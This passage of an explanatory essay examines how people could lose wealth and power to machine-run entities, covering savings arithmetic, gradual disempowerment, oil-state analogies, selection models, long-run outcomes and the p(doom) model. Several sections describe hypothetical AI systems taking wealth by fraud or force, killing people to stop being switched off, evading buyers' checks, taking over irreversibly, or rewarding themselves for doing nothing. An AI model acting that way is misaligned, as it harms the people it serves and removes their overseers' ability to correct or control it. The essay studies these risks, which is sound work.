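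High returns might make a small holding enough to live on, but even in one of the world's richest countries, the large minority with nothing to invest would depend on relatives, charity or the state from the start.

### How a lead of 99 to 1 disappears

People who do own something have a disadvantage as savers, because they have to eat. Suppose that people hold 99 per cent of all wealth and machine-run entities hold 1 per cent. Both earn the same return after paying for electricity and repairs. People spend 3 per cent of their wealth a year, and the machine-run entities reinvest everything. If H is human wealth, M is machine wealth and c is the fraction of their wealth that people spend each year, then after t years

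H/M = 99 e^(−ct)

The rate of return cancels out because both sides earn it. When c is 0.03, the ratio halves every ln 2/0.03 ≈ 23 years, and the lead is gone after ln 99/0.03 ≈ 153 years. With a return of 5 per cent, the two fortunes change as follows.

| Years | Human wealth | Machine wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 269 | 12 | 96% |
| 100 | 732 | 148 | 83% |
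| 153 | 2,120 | 2,120 | 50% |
| 200 | 5,400 | 22,000 | 20% |
| 250 | 14,700 | 268,000 | 5% |

People get steadily richer. After 250 years they own about 150 times as much as they did at the start, so they could buy far more manufactured goods. But the price of land tends to rise with total wealth, which has grown 2,800-fold. If people had sold their land along the way, they could now afford only about a twentieth as much land as they could at the start.

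The timing depends mostly on how much people spend. If they spent 10 per cent of their wealth a year, their lead would last 46 years. If they spent 3 per cent but machine-run entities earned two percentage points more, perhaps through access to better investments, it would last 92 years. Starting wealth matters less than one might expect. If the machine-run entities began with a hundredth as much, that would delay parity by only a century and a half.

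Treating people as a single saver hides differences in how much of their wealth they spend. A billionaire can live in luxury on a negligible fraction of her fortune. If families like hers owned one of the original 99 units and reinvested almost everything, their wealth would keep pace with the machines', and together they and the machines would eventually own nearly everything. Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion without mentioning machine owners. They expect the world to end up belonging to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and stop their heirs from spending the money. These conditions would favour an entity with no heirs and no desire to consume.

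### How machines come to hold wealth

The calculation assumes that machine-run entities already have something to invest. Machines can't own property in their own names today, but they could control a great deal of wealth without legal personhood. Whether the law should ever grant them personhood is a policy question.

Companies are the simplest route to a machine economy, as in Moravec's picture. Korinek regards technology firms such as Google and Facebook as the closest existing thing to artificially intelligent agents. Such firms spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018, according to the Darden School of Business. People still run these firms, but if AI systems replaced the managers and the shareholders only approved the systems' recommendations, a company could reinvest for decades without any person deciding that it should.

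Trusts and foundations would go further, because they can hold wealth that no person is entitled to spend. A rich woman might leave her fortune to a foundation to advance mathematics and appoint AI systems to run it. After her death, the foundation could do exactly what she asked while no living person benefited much from its income. American foundations must generally spend at least 5 per cent of their assets a year, but this would hardly slow the growth of one that earned 50 per cent.

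Delegation can make it harder to see who controls wealth. A pension fund might hand its investments to an AI system that its trustees no longer understand. The pensioners would still own the money on paper, and official statistics would count it as human wealth, but nobody could be sure of getting it back on demand. An AI system could also acquire wealth through fraud or, if it controlled enough robots, by force. Human owners might then lose their lead in wealth in a week, regardless of their savings rate.

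### What stands behind a title deed

Owning a share or a field means having an entry in a register that a company or government keeps. The entry has value only while courts uphold it and someone enforces their rulings. Economic models usually assume that this will continue. That assumption is reasonable for predicting next year's house prices, but it is a strong one for a world in which machines do the work of judges, police and soldiers.

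In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on assumptions, some of them absurd, that their authors don't state or even notice. This is only partly fair to Trammell and Patel, who do ask whether democracy could survive once workers had lost their economic power. But their forecast of who will own the world's wealth in the long run would mean little if those owners could not enforce their claims. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2018 that people might become too weak to defend their property.

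*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people might become that weak. It describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any machine revolt. These systems serve people today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work and thought, so they run into trouble if they treat people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

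The economy depends on people as workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and about 60 per cent of income goes to labour, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. If machines do the work, strikes lose their force, and an industry that decent people refuse to join can use AI instead. Firms that insist on human oversight fall behind firms that don't. The change may speed itself up, because students and employers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over.

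Culture has so far needed people to carry it. An ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear along with them, which limited the damage it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep such an ideology going with hardly any human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their articles became training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm and people did much of the spreading, so the case is weak evidence that culture can do without people, but it does show that a pattern can survive partly because models reproduce it easily.

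States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on human police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Robots and automated surveillance could remove that check and break up a protest before it had properly begun. Laws that AI systems drafted and interpreted might become too complicated for anyone to challenge without an AI's help.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can pass in either direction between the economy, the state and culture, so a healthy state may not correct a bad economy, and a healthy culture may not correct a bad state. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. If the state taxes those companies and supports everyone else, people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. If the state instead protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they may read.

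People could lose influence this way and still live well. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and compare it to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are flourishing in some ways although the peoples have little say in the states around them. Absolute disempowerment would come later, if people could no longer afford land and energy or count on basic freedoms.

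### How convincing the account is

Each step in Kulveit and colleagues' account is plausible, but they mostly argue for the steps without measuring them. A major uncertainty is whether people would resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, describes a related account in which AI systems come to run society and people never challenge them. Real people would surely notice some of what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition would defeat those who resisted, since a country that kept its human officers and managers would fall behind its rivals. That argument is strong if states and companies compete hard, but much weaker if a few powerful governments can agree on limits.

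People can depend on machines without becoming powerless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules. It defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A city that lets software run its traffic lights has given up very little, because it can switch the software off and send police officers to direct traffic. It would have given up much more if it had forgotten how to direct traffic, or if the software could overrule the council.

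People might also lose influence to other people before they lose it to AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems alone. During that time, the people who gained influence would have little reason to object.

### The lesson of the oil states

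Kulveit and colleagues look for a precedent in countries that depend on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states. A government funded by oil has less need to tax its citizens, and so less need to bargain with them. It can use the money to keep the army and the richest families loyal. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the same reasoning to governments that would depend on taxes from AI companies, and concludes that they should pass such taxes early, while they still have a reason to share the proceeds.

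The political part of the comparison fits some countries well. Saudi Arabia, for example, does not tax its citizens' wages and holds no national elections. The economic part fits less well. *Token Taxes* claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Venezuela has suffered terrible poverty, but the claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens' healthcare, schooling and public-sector jobs.

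Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is, which suggests that a country with sound institutions can grow rich from resources and keep those institutions. Oil producers are less democratic than other countries on average, but researchers disagree about how much of this is due to oil, since many of these countries were authoritarian before they found any. Kulveit and colleagues use the comparison as an illustration and do not test it.

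Qatar and the United Arab Emirates offer owners a more encouraging precedent, though an ugly one. Citizens are only about a tenth of the population and migrants do most of the work, yet citizens have most of the privileges. A group can therefore live comfortably on what others produce, even when the others are more numerous and more useful. People would want roughly this from a machine economy, but it works in the Gulf because rulers who favour the citizens control the police and the army.

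The oil comparison is too mild in one respect, because every oil state still needs people as soldiers, police officers and officials, and most Norwegian adults work and pay tax. No government has yet been able to do without people, so even the worst oil state is not evidence of how a government that didn't need them would behave.

### Owners who end up with nothing

People might lose everything even if the courts worked perfectly. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which consumers own all the firms and all the electricity, and firms can unplug any machine. Each machine's software determines how many copies of itself the machine makes before it starts producing consumer goods. Machines wear out after one period, the supply of electricity is fixed, and copying sometimes introduces a small error into the software.

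Suppose a machine with e units of electricity produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output, and there are 100 units of electricity. People do best with 100 machines that each get one unit of electricity. Each machine then makes two units of output, for a total of 200. Replacing the machines uses 100 of these units, and people consume the other 100.

Suppose a copying error produces a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself. If buyers can't tell it from the others, its line grows by 10 per cent a generation, or about a thousandfold in 73 generations. As such lines spread, each machine gets less electricity. The economy ends up with 300 machines that each receive a third of a unit, which is only enough to make one replacement. People still own all 300 machines, but the machines and the electricity are worth nothing because they no longer produce anything people want.

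Markets can prevent this if buyers understand the software completely. Buyers then refuse to pay for machines that copy themselves too much, so firms have no reason to buy the electricity for extra copies. Ely and Szentes prove that the best arrangement can be stable in this case, but they also find that almost complete understanding may not be enough.

Suppose buyers can measure how many copies a machine made to within 0.1 of a machine, with larger errors steadily rarer up to that limit. A machine that makes exactly one copy never reads above 1.1, so buyers scrap all the copies of any machine that does. A machine that makes 1.05 copies reads above 1.1 about one time in eight, and its line dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies does so only one time in 200, and its line grows by about half a per cent a generation. More accurate measurements would catch this machine, but an even smaller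 deviation would get through. Ely and Szentes conclude that, unless buyers understand the machines perfectly, the only stable outcome is that people consume nothing.

The result holds only if errors become vanishingly rare near their maximum size. If all errors up to 10 per cent were equally common, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would exceed the limit one time in twenty, and scrapping its copies would wipe out the line. The model also doesn't specify how long the process would take, and a line that grows by half a per cent a generation needs about 140 generations to double. Most importantly, people in the model can't rewrite software or ban a type of machine. Real governments would probably try both as the shops emptied. The model is better evidence that ownership and prices alone might not protect people than that people would do nothing.

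In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich criticise AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's broader claim that natural selection will give AI systems drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources. Selection can also produce obedience. Farmers have bred placid cattle for thousands of years, and people might likewise keep the AI systems that serve them well and discard the rest. Ely and Szentes's model shows where this could fail, because a farmer can tell which bull is dangerous more easily than a buyer can tell what a machine will do.

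### What might protect human owners

Aligned AI systems, which reliably do what their owners want, could defend their owners' interests by voting their shares, checking on their fund managers and warning them when a new law threatened their savings. Machine-run entities would then hoard wealth only if some person wanted them to. This argument depends almost entirely on alignment. Even with alignment, Kulveit and colleagues stress, every system can follow its instructions while society as a whole moves in a direction people don't want. Each shareholder's AI might correctly advise replacing the last human managers because competitors had done so, even if all the shareholders would prefer that nobody did. Capable AI systems could help people negotiate a way out, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates for this purpose. But people with little money might have weaker delegates, and people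 with none might have to rely on whatever the state provided.

Pensioners, children and people too ill to work are evidence that people can keep their rights and incomes without working, and some of these groups have never had economic power. However, they live among workers who love them, who expect to grow old themselves and whom the state still needs. If nobody's work mattered, there would be no such workers to speak up for everyone else. Pensioners also have votes, but these help only as long as those who control the police and the army respect elections. English landowners are a better comparison for a whole class that lives on property. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's point that the landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite its strong starting position. Yet many landed families stayed rich for generations, because the new elite left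 property law largely in place.

States can also tax machine wealth, and a modest tax would have a large effect. If people spend 3 per cent of their wealth a year, and the state gives them 1 per cent of machine wealth a year, their share of all wealth settles at one third instead of falling towards zero. With a 2 per cent tax, it settles at two thirds. Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier in one way, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work.

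Collecting the tax would be harder. Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she puts all her new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of her capital after around a decade at a 5 per cent return, or in less than a year at 100 per cent. Machines might also move to international waters or into space. The country that attracted the most capital could outgrow the rest and become too strong for them to threaten. A tax on machine wealth therefore requires governments that want to help their citizens and have the power to make the owners of machines pay.

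Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some power even without economic leverage, because political power can also come from the ability to cause destruction. They hope for a system in which many people have enough of this power to demand a say, but not enough to destroy the world. It is hard to see how anyone would design such a balance. A government with automated police might take this power away, and if it didn't, one angry person could do enormous harm.

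Machines may find property rules useful. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, discusses the case for letting AI systems own property. AI systems that traded with one another would need secure ownership, and if some of them seized human property, the rest might fear being next. This argument could hold even if the AI systems did not care about people and people could not defend their property by force. It assumes that many AI systems have similar strength, since one that dominated the rest would have little to fear from setting a bad precedent. It also assumes that they would see an attack on human owners as a threat to themselves.

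History gives reason to doubt that AI systems would respect human property rights. European settlers in North America respected one another's land titles while they took land from the people who already lived there. Owners can also lose their land legally. If AI systems came to dominate a legislature, it could tax every plot of land according to what a data centre would earn there, and most homeowners would have to sell.

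## Possible long-run outcomes

Losing their property doesn't determine what happens to people in the long run. Homeowners who had to sell to data centres might go hungry, or they might live comfortably on an allowance from the legislature whose taxes forced them to sell. Writers have imagined dozens of futures for humans and machines, but many differ only in superficial details. Four tests identify the differences that matter.

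One test of a long-run outcome is whether machines still need people, since people whose work is essential can refuse to do it. Another is whether people hold claims to land, energy or income that somebody will enforce even when the machines would prefer otherwise. An allowance that machines can stop at will isn't such a claim. A third is whether people and machines compete for the same resources. When cars run on fuel made from crops, drivers bid against people who need to eat, and Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, attributes recent famines partly to biofuels. The last is who can change the arrangement once it is in place.

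The number of machines is not one of the tests. The world has about 1.7 billion motor vehicles, as Zaccone and colleagues point out, but they have no authority over people.

| Outcome | Do machines need people? | Do people hold enforceable claims? | Do the two compete for resources? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting mutual dependence | Yes | Yes, backed by the threat to stop work | Somewhat | Both sides, at a cost to themselves |
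| Humans as owners | No | Yes, through property, votes and taxes | Yes | People, while the law holds |
| Two separate economies | No | Yes, over their own territory | Little | Each side within its own territory |
| Protected minority | No | No | Yes, but the machines hold back | Machines, or their few owners |
| Slow displacement | Less and less | On paper, then not at all | Yes | Nobody, once it is well advanced |
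| Deliberate elimination | No | No | Usually | Whoever controls the machines |
| Merger | The question loses its meaning | Altered people do, others may not | Altered people compete with unaltered ones | Altered people |
| Stalled self-sufficiency | Yes | Yes, though perhaps only some people | Somewhat | People |

Different groups of people could experience different outcomes from the table at the same time, and some of the outcomes are not final. Moravec's forecast includes several of them in sequence.

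### People who are still needed

The economist Tyler Cowen expects people and machines to go on depending on each other. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quotes his view that smart machines will always complement people, though not always the same people. A doctor had described her work to him, and it sounded more like that of a therapist, friend and motivational coach. He expects people who work well with machines to become very rich and pay others for this kind of personal service.

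Cowen's prediction depends on the rich customers being human. A machine economy without human owners would not need motivational coaches, so the economy depends on this kind of work only because humans own it. That dependence would be more secure if people did something in production that machines could never learn, but nobody has identified such a task.

Being needed for work does not guarantee people a good life, as slave plantations showed. Pueyo, an ecologist, suggests that people might stay in work because their bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while machines use up scarce minerals. In his scenario, firms would pay people just enough to survive and train them to crave work and shopping.

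If self-sufficiency stalled, daily life might look much the same, but people would be doing jobs that machines might yet take over. Progress might stall because robots keep wearing out too fast, or because firms never find it worth automating the odd jobs that Lee describes. Governments might also stop it on purpose. The physicist Max Tegmark sketches a dozen futures in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In two of them people prevent superhuman AI, in one through a surveillance state and in the other by returning to a simpler way of life modelled on the Amish.

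A physical obstacle could permanently keep machines from becoming self-sufficient, but a ban would have to hold every year. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody would break the ban, it would have about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. Machines' continued dependence on people wouldn't protect everyone equally. If ten million technicians could keep the machines running, they could demand a lot in return for their work, while the other eight billion people would have no essential labour to withhold.

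### A retirement for the whole species

Moravec gives the best-known account of people living on machine output, though in it humans control the companies more through the state than by owning shares. Taxes on fully automated companies would pay for pensions, and governments would gradually lower the retirement age to birth. Only humans would vote. Company law would be built into the machines' motives. It would require law-abiding companies to act together against outlaws and overgrown companies to split up. Communities that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away.

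The scheme depends on this built-in law keeping its meaning while companies far cleverer than the voters interpret it. Moravec expected companies to find creative readings of the law, and to study their customers closely enough to steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who set the taxes, so companies could presumably persuade them to lower those taxes. According to Elon University's page on Moravec, he agreed with an interviewer that the system was unstable, and said everything would depend on how people made the machines and the laws that controlled them.

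In Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, humans have retired and live on investments. The workers are "ems" (short for emulations), software copies of particular human brains that typically run about a thousand times as fast as a person. Ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities, ordinary people live elsewhere, and the economy doubles roughly every month. At that growth rate, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year, so even small savers could buy a great many manufactured goods.

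Hanson expects ems to leave the retirees' wealth alone because the same laws protect the ems' own. His account depends on ems obeying those laws for what would be a very long time to them, since two calendar years would feel like two thousand to a typical em. Ems would at least remember having been human, but AI systems without a human past might have less reason to care about the retirees.

Even loyal machines could fail the people who depend on them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes an AI that runs everything and then stops working, perhaps because it has found a way to reward itself for doing nothing. The people it supported would be left with factories they could not operate or repair, much like the characters in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops".

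### Two economies side by side

People who lived apart from the machine economy wouldn't depend on its taxes or dividends. They could farm, build and trade among themselves, using machines simple enough for them to control. They would be poor compared with Hanson's retirees, but a bad year in the machine economy wouldn't ruin them. In one of Tegmark's scenarios, property rights divide the Earth into zones for machines, zones for humans and mixed zones. Moravec puts more distance between humans and machines by sending most heavy industry into space.

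Machines would have good reasons to move into space. Sunlight is plentiful there, electronics tolerate a vacuum better than people do, and Moravec expects high taxes on large, dangerous plants to drive research off the planet. But the Earth already has factories and rich ores, and distance slows communication. A radio signal takes more than a second to reach the Moon and many minutes to reach the asteroid belt, which are long delays for machines that compute quickly.

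Even if most machines left the Earth, their numbers here might soon recover. If 99 per cent left and the rest doubled in number every year, there would be as many as before in less than seven years. The attractions of space would keep machines and humans apart only if something also limited the growth of the machine population that stayed.

Humans and machines on the same planet would share an atmosphere, so waste heat from a machine zone in the Sahara would warm farms in France. Moving industry into space would remove most of that problem, but both sides would still use the space around the Earth. Debris from one side's satellites could wreck the other's, and an industry able to steer asteroids could direct one at a city.

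Humans and machines would also share the Sun. If machines surrounded it with solar collectors, they would have to leave a gap or the Earth would freeze. They would lose very little energy by doing so, since the Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that the small size of the loss is no reason for machines to accept it. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and billionaires don't give $77 to everyone who asks. His argument is sound for machines that care nothing about people, but machines with even very slight concern for people would leave the gap.

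Someone would also have to enforce the boundary. Moravec suggests extending the companies' policing duties into a planetary defence, with Earth's machines protecting people from those in space. He also expects machines in space to rewrite themselves until their built-in laws hardly matter, and to develop faster than "Earth's tame economy". Earth's machines would therefore fall further behind the ones they were guarding against.

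Expanding into space would not relieve the pressure for ever. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* points out that the volume a population can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while the population can grow exponentially. Machines that had spread outwards for a century at nearly the speed of light could reach eight times as much space by the end of the next century. That is room for three doublings, which a population that doubled every year would use up in three years.

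Moravec did not expect the separation to last. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* (Blair), he describes machines near the Earth turning the matter around them into computers. An extract from his book, printed with the interview, describes an expanding bubble of computation that absorbs everything it meets, including whole biospheres, whose inhabitants might carry on as simulations without noticing the change. In the summary of *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), Moravec's machine civilisation also spreads through space and eventually takes in the Earth. Unless people can defend the boundary themselves, or have guards that can keep up with the machines, living apart from them becomes hard to distinguish from living on a reserve.

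### Life on a reserve

In one possible outcome, humans are a protected minority who have land and energy because the machines, or the few people who own the machines, choose not to take these resources. Bernal's "human zoo" is an early example, and Tegmark imagines a zookeeper AI whose humans resent being kept. This outcome depends on the machines or their owners continuing to want people around.

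In the happiest outcome Growiec and Prettner analyse, which they call "cornucopia", an AI with perfectly good intentions takes over irreversibly and makes everyone rich. People cannot change the arrangement, so much depends on how the AI adds up their welfare. Maximising average welfare might call for a small population, which Growiec and Prettner note the AI could achieve by anything from birth control to killing. Maximising total welfare might instead call for an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living.

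Horses are the usual example of a population that machines made redundant. Bostrom recounts that the United States had about 26 million of them in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. The comparison usually serves as a warning about wages, but horses did not go extinct. Their numbers have recovered to several million, mainly because people enjoy riding. Federal law has also protected wild horses on public land since 1971, though officials decide how many the land can support and round up the rest. People start with advantages that horses lacked. Horses had no votes or land, they didn't build the first tractors, and their owners decided whether they bred. The comparison would apply to people only after they had lost all those advantages.

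Colonised peoples are a closer match for humans living beside machines, since they owned land, signed treaties and fought back. An 1868 treaty reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux, but the United States took them in 1877, after prospectors found gold. Tribal land in the United States shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. If only the stronger side can enforce a reserve, it may last only until the land becomes valuable.

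The history of colonisation is in some ways too pessimistic a guide. Epidemics did much of the damage in the Americas, and the colonised peoples had not designed the newcomers or written their laws. Settlers also wanted farmland, whereas machines might prefer sunlight in space. But the history is too optimistic in another way, because colonisers were human. The people they conquered could appeal to their consciences, master their skills and, in many countries, win independence, whereas people may never be able to catch up with machines by studying.

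The Amish seem to be the most encouraging example. About 400,000 of them live in North America, and their numbers double roughly every twenty years although they refuse much modern technology. Moravec mentions them as a model for communities that prefer an earlier way of life. But they are part of the wider economy. They buy farmland at market prices, sell goods to outsiders and use public roads and hospitals. Expensive land has pushed many of them out of farming and into workshops. They are also pacifists who rely on other people's police and army.

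Their success shows that a weaker group can thrive under the protection of a stronger one. But their neighbours are fellow humans who want what they make, and their constitution protects religious minorities. Humans beside a self-sufficient machine economy might have none of these advantages.

### Displacement and elimination

Displacement needs no decision to get rid of people. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could go on until people could no longer afford the land and energy they live on. Pueyo shows how this might happen even if every AI did exactly what its company wanted. Firms, he argues, grow out of the earnings they keep, which are

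F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

where F is output, w and L are wages and labour, K is capital, i is what the firm pays its owners and lenders for each unit of capital, δ is wear and g is tax. A firm that pays people less in wages, dividends or taxes can grow faster. Pueyo expects firms with no human owners to outgrow the rest, until the economy consists of firms that invest in one another for nobody's benefit.

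Executives and shareholders would be no safer than anyone else. Pueyo writes that, in ecological terms, a human who drew profits from such firms would be a parasite on something cleverer. Parasites in nature make up for heavy losses by breeding fast, which people can't do. Firms that selection had shaped purely for growth would also have no affection for people. Pueyo leaves affection out of his comparison, though it is why cats flourish while living off a cleverer species. He assumes that governments do little except serve markets, and the outcome he describes requires this to stay true throughout the process.

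Natural selection might also favour AIs that treat people fairly well, but *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* finds that this degree of alignment may not be enough to sustain the human population. For example, buyers might always choose the AI that harms them least, even if every AI on the market does them some harm.

Poverty alone would probably not kill the last humans. A few million might survive on land that machines don't use because it is too steep or barren. Displacement would lead to extinction only if machines used almost all land and resources, or changed the climate or the air so much that nobody could live outdoors.

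Bostrom suggests that the same competition among the machines themselves might favour the digital minds that used the fewest resources for their work, and that conscious experience might turn out to be unnecessary. The result would be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody in it to benefit, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. This depends on unconscious systems being able to do all the same work without using more resources, and nobody knows whether they could.

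Deliberate elimination would be quicker, and Tegmark includes it in his list of possible futures as "conquest". Machines might kill people to take their land and energy, or to stop them from switching the machines off or building a rival AI. The second motive could apply even to people who owned nothing and used very little. A small group of humans in command of the machines might have similar reasons to kill everyone else. Unless the killers did not care about their own survival, they would need the machines to be self-sufficient first.

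### Becoming the machines

Some people might avoid displacement by becoming machines. The Futurist (1999) reports that Moravec expects artificial substitutes for every part of the body, including the neurons, and expects that people will be able to upload themselves into computers. He would require anyone who went beyond broadly human limits to give up the vote, the pension and the right to live on Earth, in return for a payment large enough to set up a home in space. Voters might allow one copy of the person to stay on Earth, psychologically altered to prefer staying.

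The reason for such strictness is that software can multiply. One upload that doubled its number every day would outnumber humanity in 33 days. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 17* observes that people want everyone to have a vote, almost everyone to be free to reproduce and nobody to be able to buy an election. The commenter adds that it will be hard to keep all three once people can pay to create new minds. The guide also reports Bostrom's argument that if a common pool supported every new mind, the population would probably grow until resources ran short, but parents who had to support their own offspring would have a reason to stop.

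Merger depends on an upload being the same person as the original rather than someone else with her memories. It also depends on minds of human origin keeping up with minds that engineers designed from scratch. Moravec expects former humans and former companies to exchange so many improvements that their origins blur, and he warns that those who leave the Earth early may eat people who leave later. A former human who replaced every trait that slowed her down might survive only in the sense that a firm survives after changing its staff, products and name.

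### How much risk would be worth taking?

Growiec and Prettner have put some of these outcomes into a single calculation. In their scenario tree, p₁ is the chance that AI arrives that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the world's main decisions. After a takeover, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing. If its goals start out good, p₄ is the chance that it fails to correct them as circumstances change. The chance of "doom", meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

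p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are one half, the total is about 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner do not claim to know the real values. They ask how much risk a planner who cared only about human welfare would accept in return for faster growth.

In the model's main case, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year without a machine takeover and by 30 per cent a year after one, because slow human decisions no longer hold the economy back. In this case, energy never runs short, the planner discounts future welfare by 3 per cent a year, and extinction has a value of zero whatever the machines do afterwards. The planner would accept a takeover only if the chance of immediate extinction were no more than 0.28 per cent. If extinction were certain but delayed, it would have to be at least 196 years away. If growth kept raising the danger, the planner would reject a takeover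 altogether.

These answers depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the main case, welfare at consumption C is

u = 2(1 − 1/√C)

which can never exceed 2, however rich people become. If welfare instead rises with the logarithm of consumption, which has no ceiling, the acceptable risk jumps from 0.28 to 45 per cent. With a formula that levels off faster than the main one, it drops to about 0.001 per cent.

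The acceptable risk also depends on the scale of C, which is a multiple of the bare minimum on which a person can live. The published results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. People would then already have 99.5 per cent of all the welfare that consumption could ever bring, so growth could add almost nothing. If present consumption were 100 times the minimum, the acceptable risk under the same formula would be about 6 per cent, so the 0.28 per cent figure results mostly from the chosen scale. But even 6 per cent is below the 10 per cent or more that several heads of AI companies have mentioned as the chance of doom, so the general warning still holds.

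A more basic limitation is that the tree has few branches. Immediate misalignment always leads to extinction in the calculation, which excludes an AI that cares little about people but lets them live on a reserve. The planner also can't have explosive growth without a takeover, whereas in Binder's model an economy could double every year or two with people still in charge.

### The dispute over machine successors

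Growiec and Prettner take a side in an argument about value when they score extinction at zero, and Moravec took the opposite side. The Futurist quotes him as calling intelligent machines the "children of our minds", and Platt reports him asking whether anyone really wants more millennia of "the same old human soap opera". In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that machines could carry on human culture "without us, and without the genes that built us". He valued humanity for its knowledge and capacity to grow, and he thought machines would take both much further. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, has also urged people to prepare for succession rather than fear it.

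Machine successors would differ from children in ways that weaken the comparison. Having a child doesn't usually kill the parents, and parents don't decide whether other people will have grandchildren. Engineers who built humanity's successors would be choosing for billions of people who had never agreed to it. Children also tend to resemble their parents, whereas Moravec's machines redesign themselves and absorb one another until little that is human may be left.

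Much of the dispute over machine successors would disappear if they felt nothing. Few people would welcome a civilisation with no conscious inhabitants, which Bostrom compares to a Disneyland without children. But there is no accepted way to tell whether a machine is conscious. How humans disappeared would also matter. Someone might accept a gradual succession in which people chose to have fewer children or to upload themselves, but condemn one that began with mass murder.

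People disagree about whether machine successors should replace humans, even if the successors would be conscious, wise and happier. Those who think the best future is the one with the most welfare should then prefer the successors, provided there were enough of them. The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected this reasoning in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined benevolent and superior aliens concluding that the universe would be better without humans, and thought the right response to a human who agreed was to ask which side that person was on. On this view, loyalty to humanity needs no justification, just as a mother needs none for saving her own child first. Critics call such loyalty speciesism and compare it to racism. Tegmark recounts that Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in an argument about the future of AI.

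In Growiec and Prettner's model, the risk of immediate extinction that a planner would accept depends heavily on how much a world of successors counts. If it counted for 90 per cent as much as a human "cornucopia", the acceptable risk would rise tenfold, from 0.28 to 2.8 per cent, and if it counted equally, the planner would accept any risk.

The two sides might still agree to wait until there is a way to tell whether a machine feels anything. Even someone who hopes for machine heirs has a reason to wait, because people who survive can build successors later, but successors that turned out to feel nothing would have no reason to bring people back.

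## Policies that would keep humans provided for and in control

People can wait only if they can support themselves in the meantime and still decide what gets built. In 2018 Korinek proposed three government policies for an economy in which people and machines compete for scarce land and energy: paying everyone a subsistence income, reserving some property for humans, or steering technical progress. Others have since proposed public ownership of machines, new taxes, and property rights for the AI systems themselves. Someone would have to enforce any of these policies once machines no longer depend on human work.

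### What it would cost to support everyone

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, argues that governments could make up for workers' lost wages with "a small sliver" of the output that advanced AI would add. Paying 8 billion people $5,000 a year would cost $40 trillion, which at first would be a third of world output of roughly $120 trillion. The table shows how that share changes if output grows at 2 per cent a year or at 18 per cent, the rate in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

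| Years from now | 2% growth | 18% growth | 18% growth, dearer land and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 27% | 6.4% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 22% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| 30 | 18% | 0.2% | 3.5% |

In the last column, $500 of the original $5,000 pays for land and energy, whose price rises in step with output while other prices stay the same. After 20 years a person needs about $18,000 to buy what $5,000 buys now, and the cost to the economy never falls below 3.3 per cent of output. Korinek noted in 2018 that technology might lower the subsistence income people need. If food production needed half as much land and energy, for example, the minimum cost to the economy would fall too.

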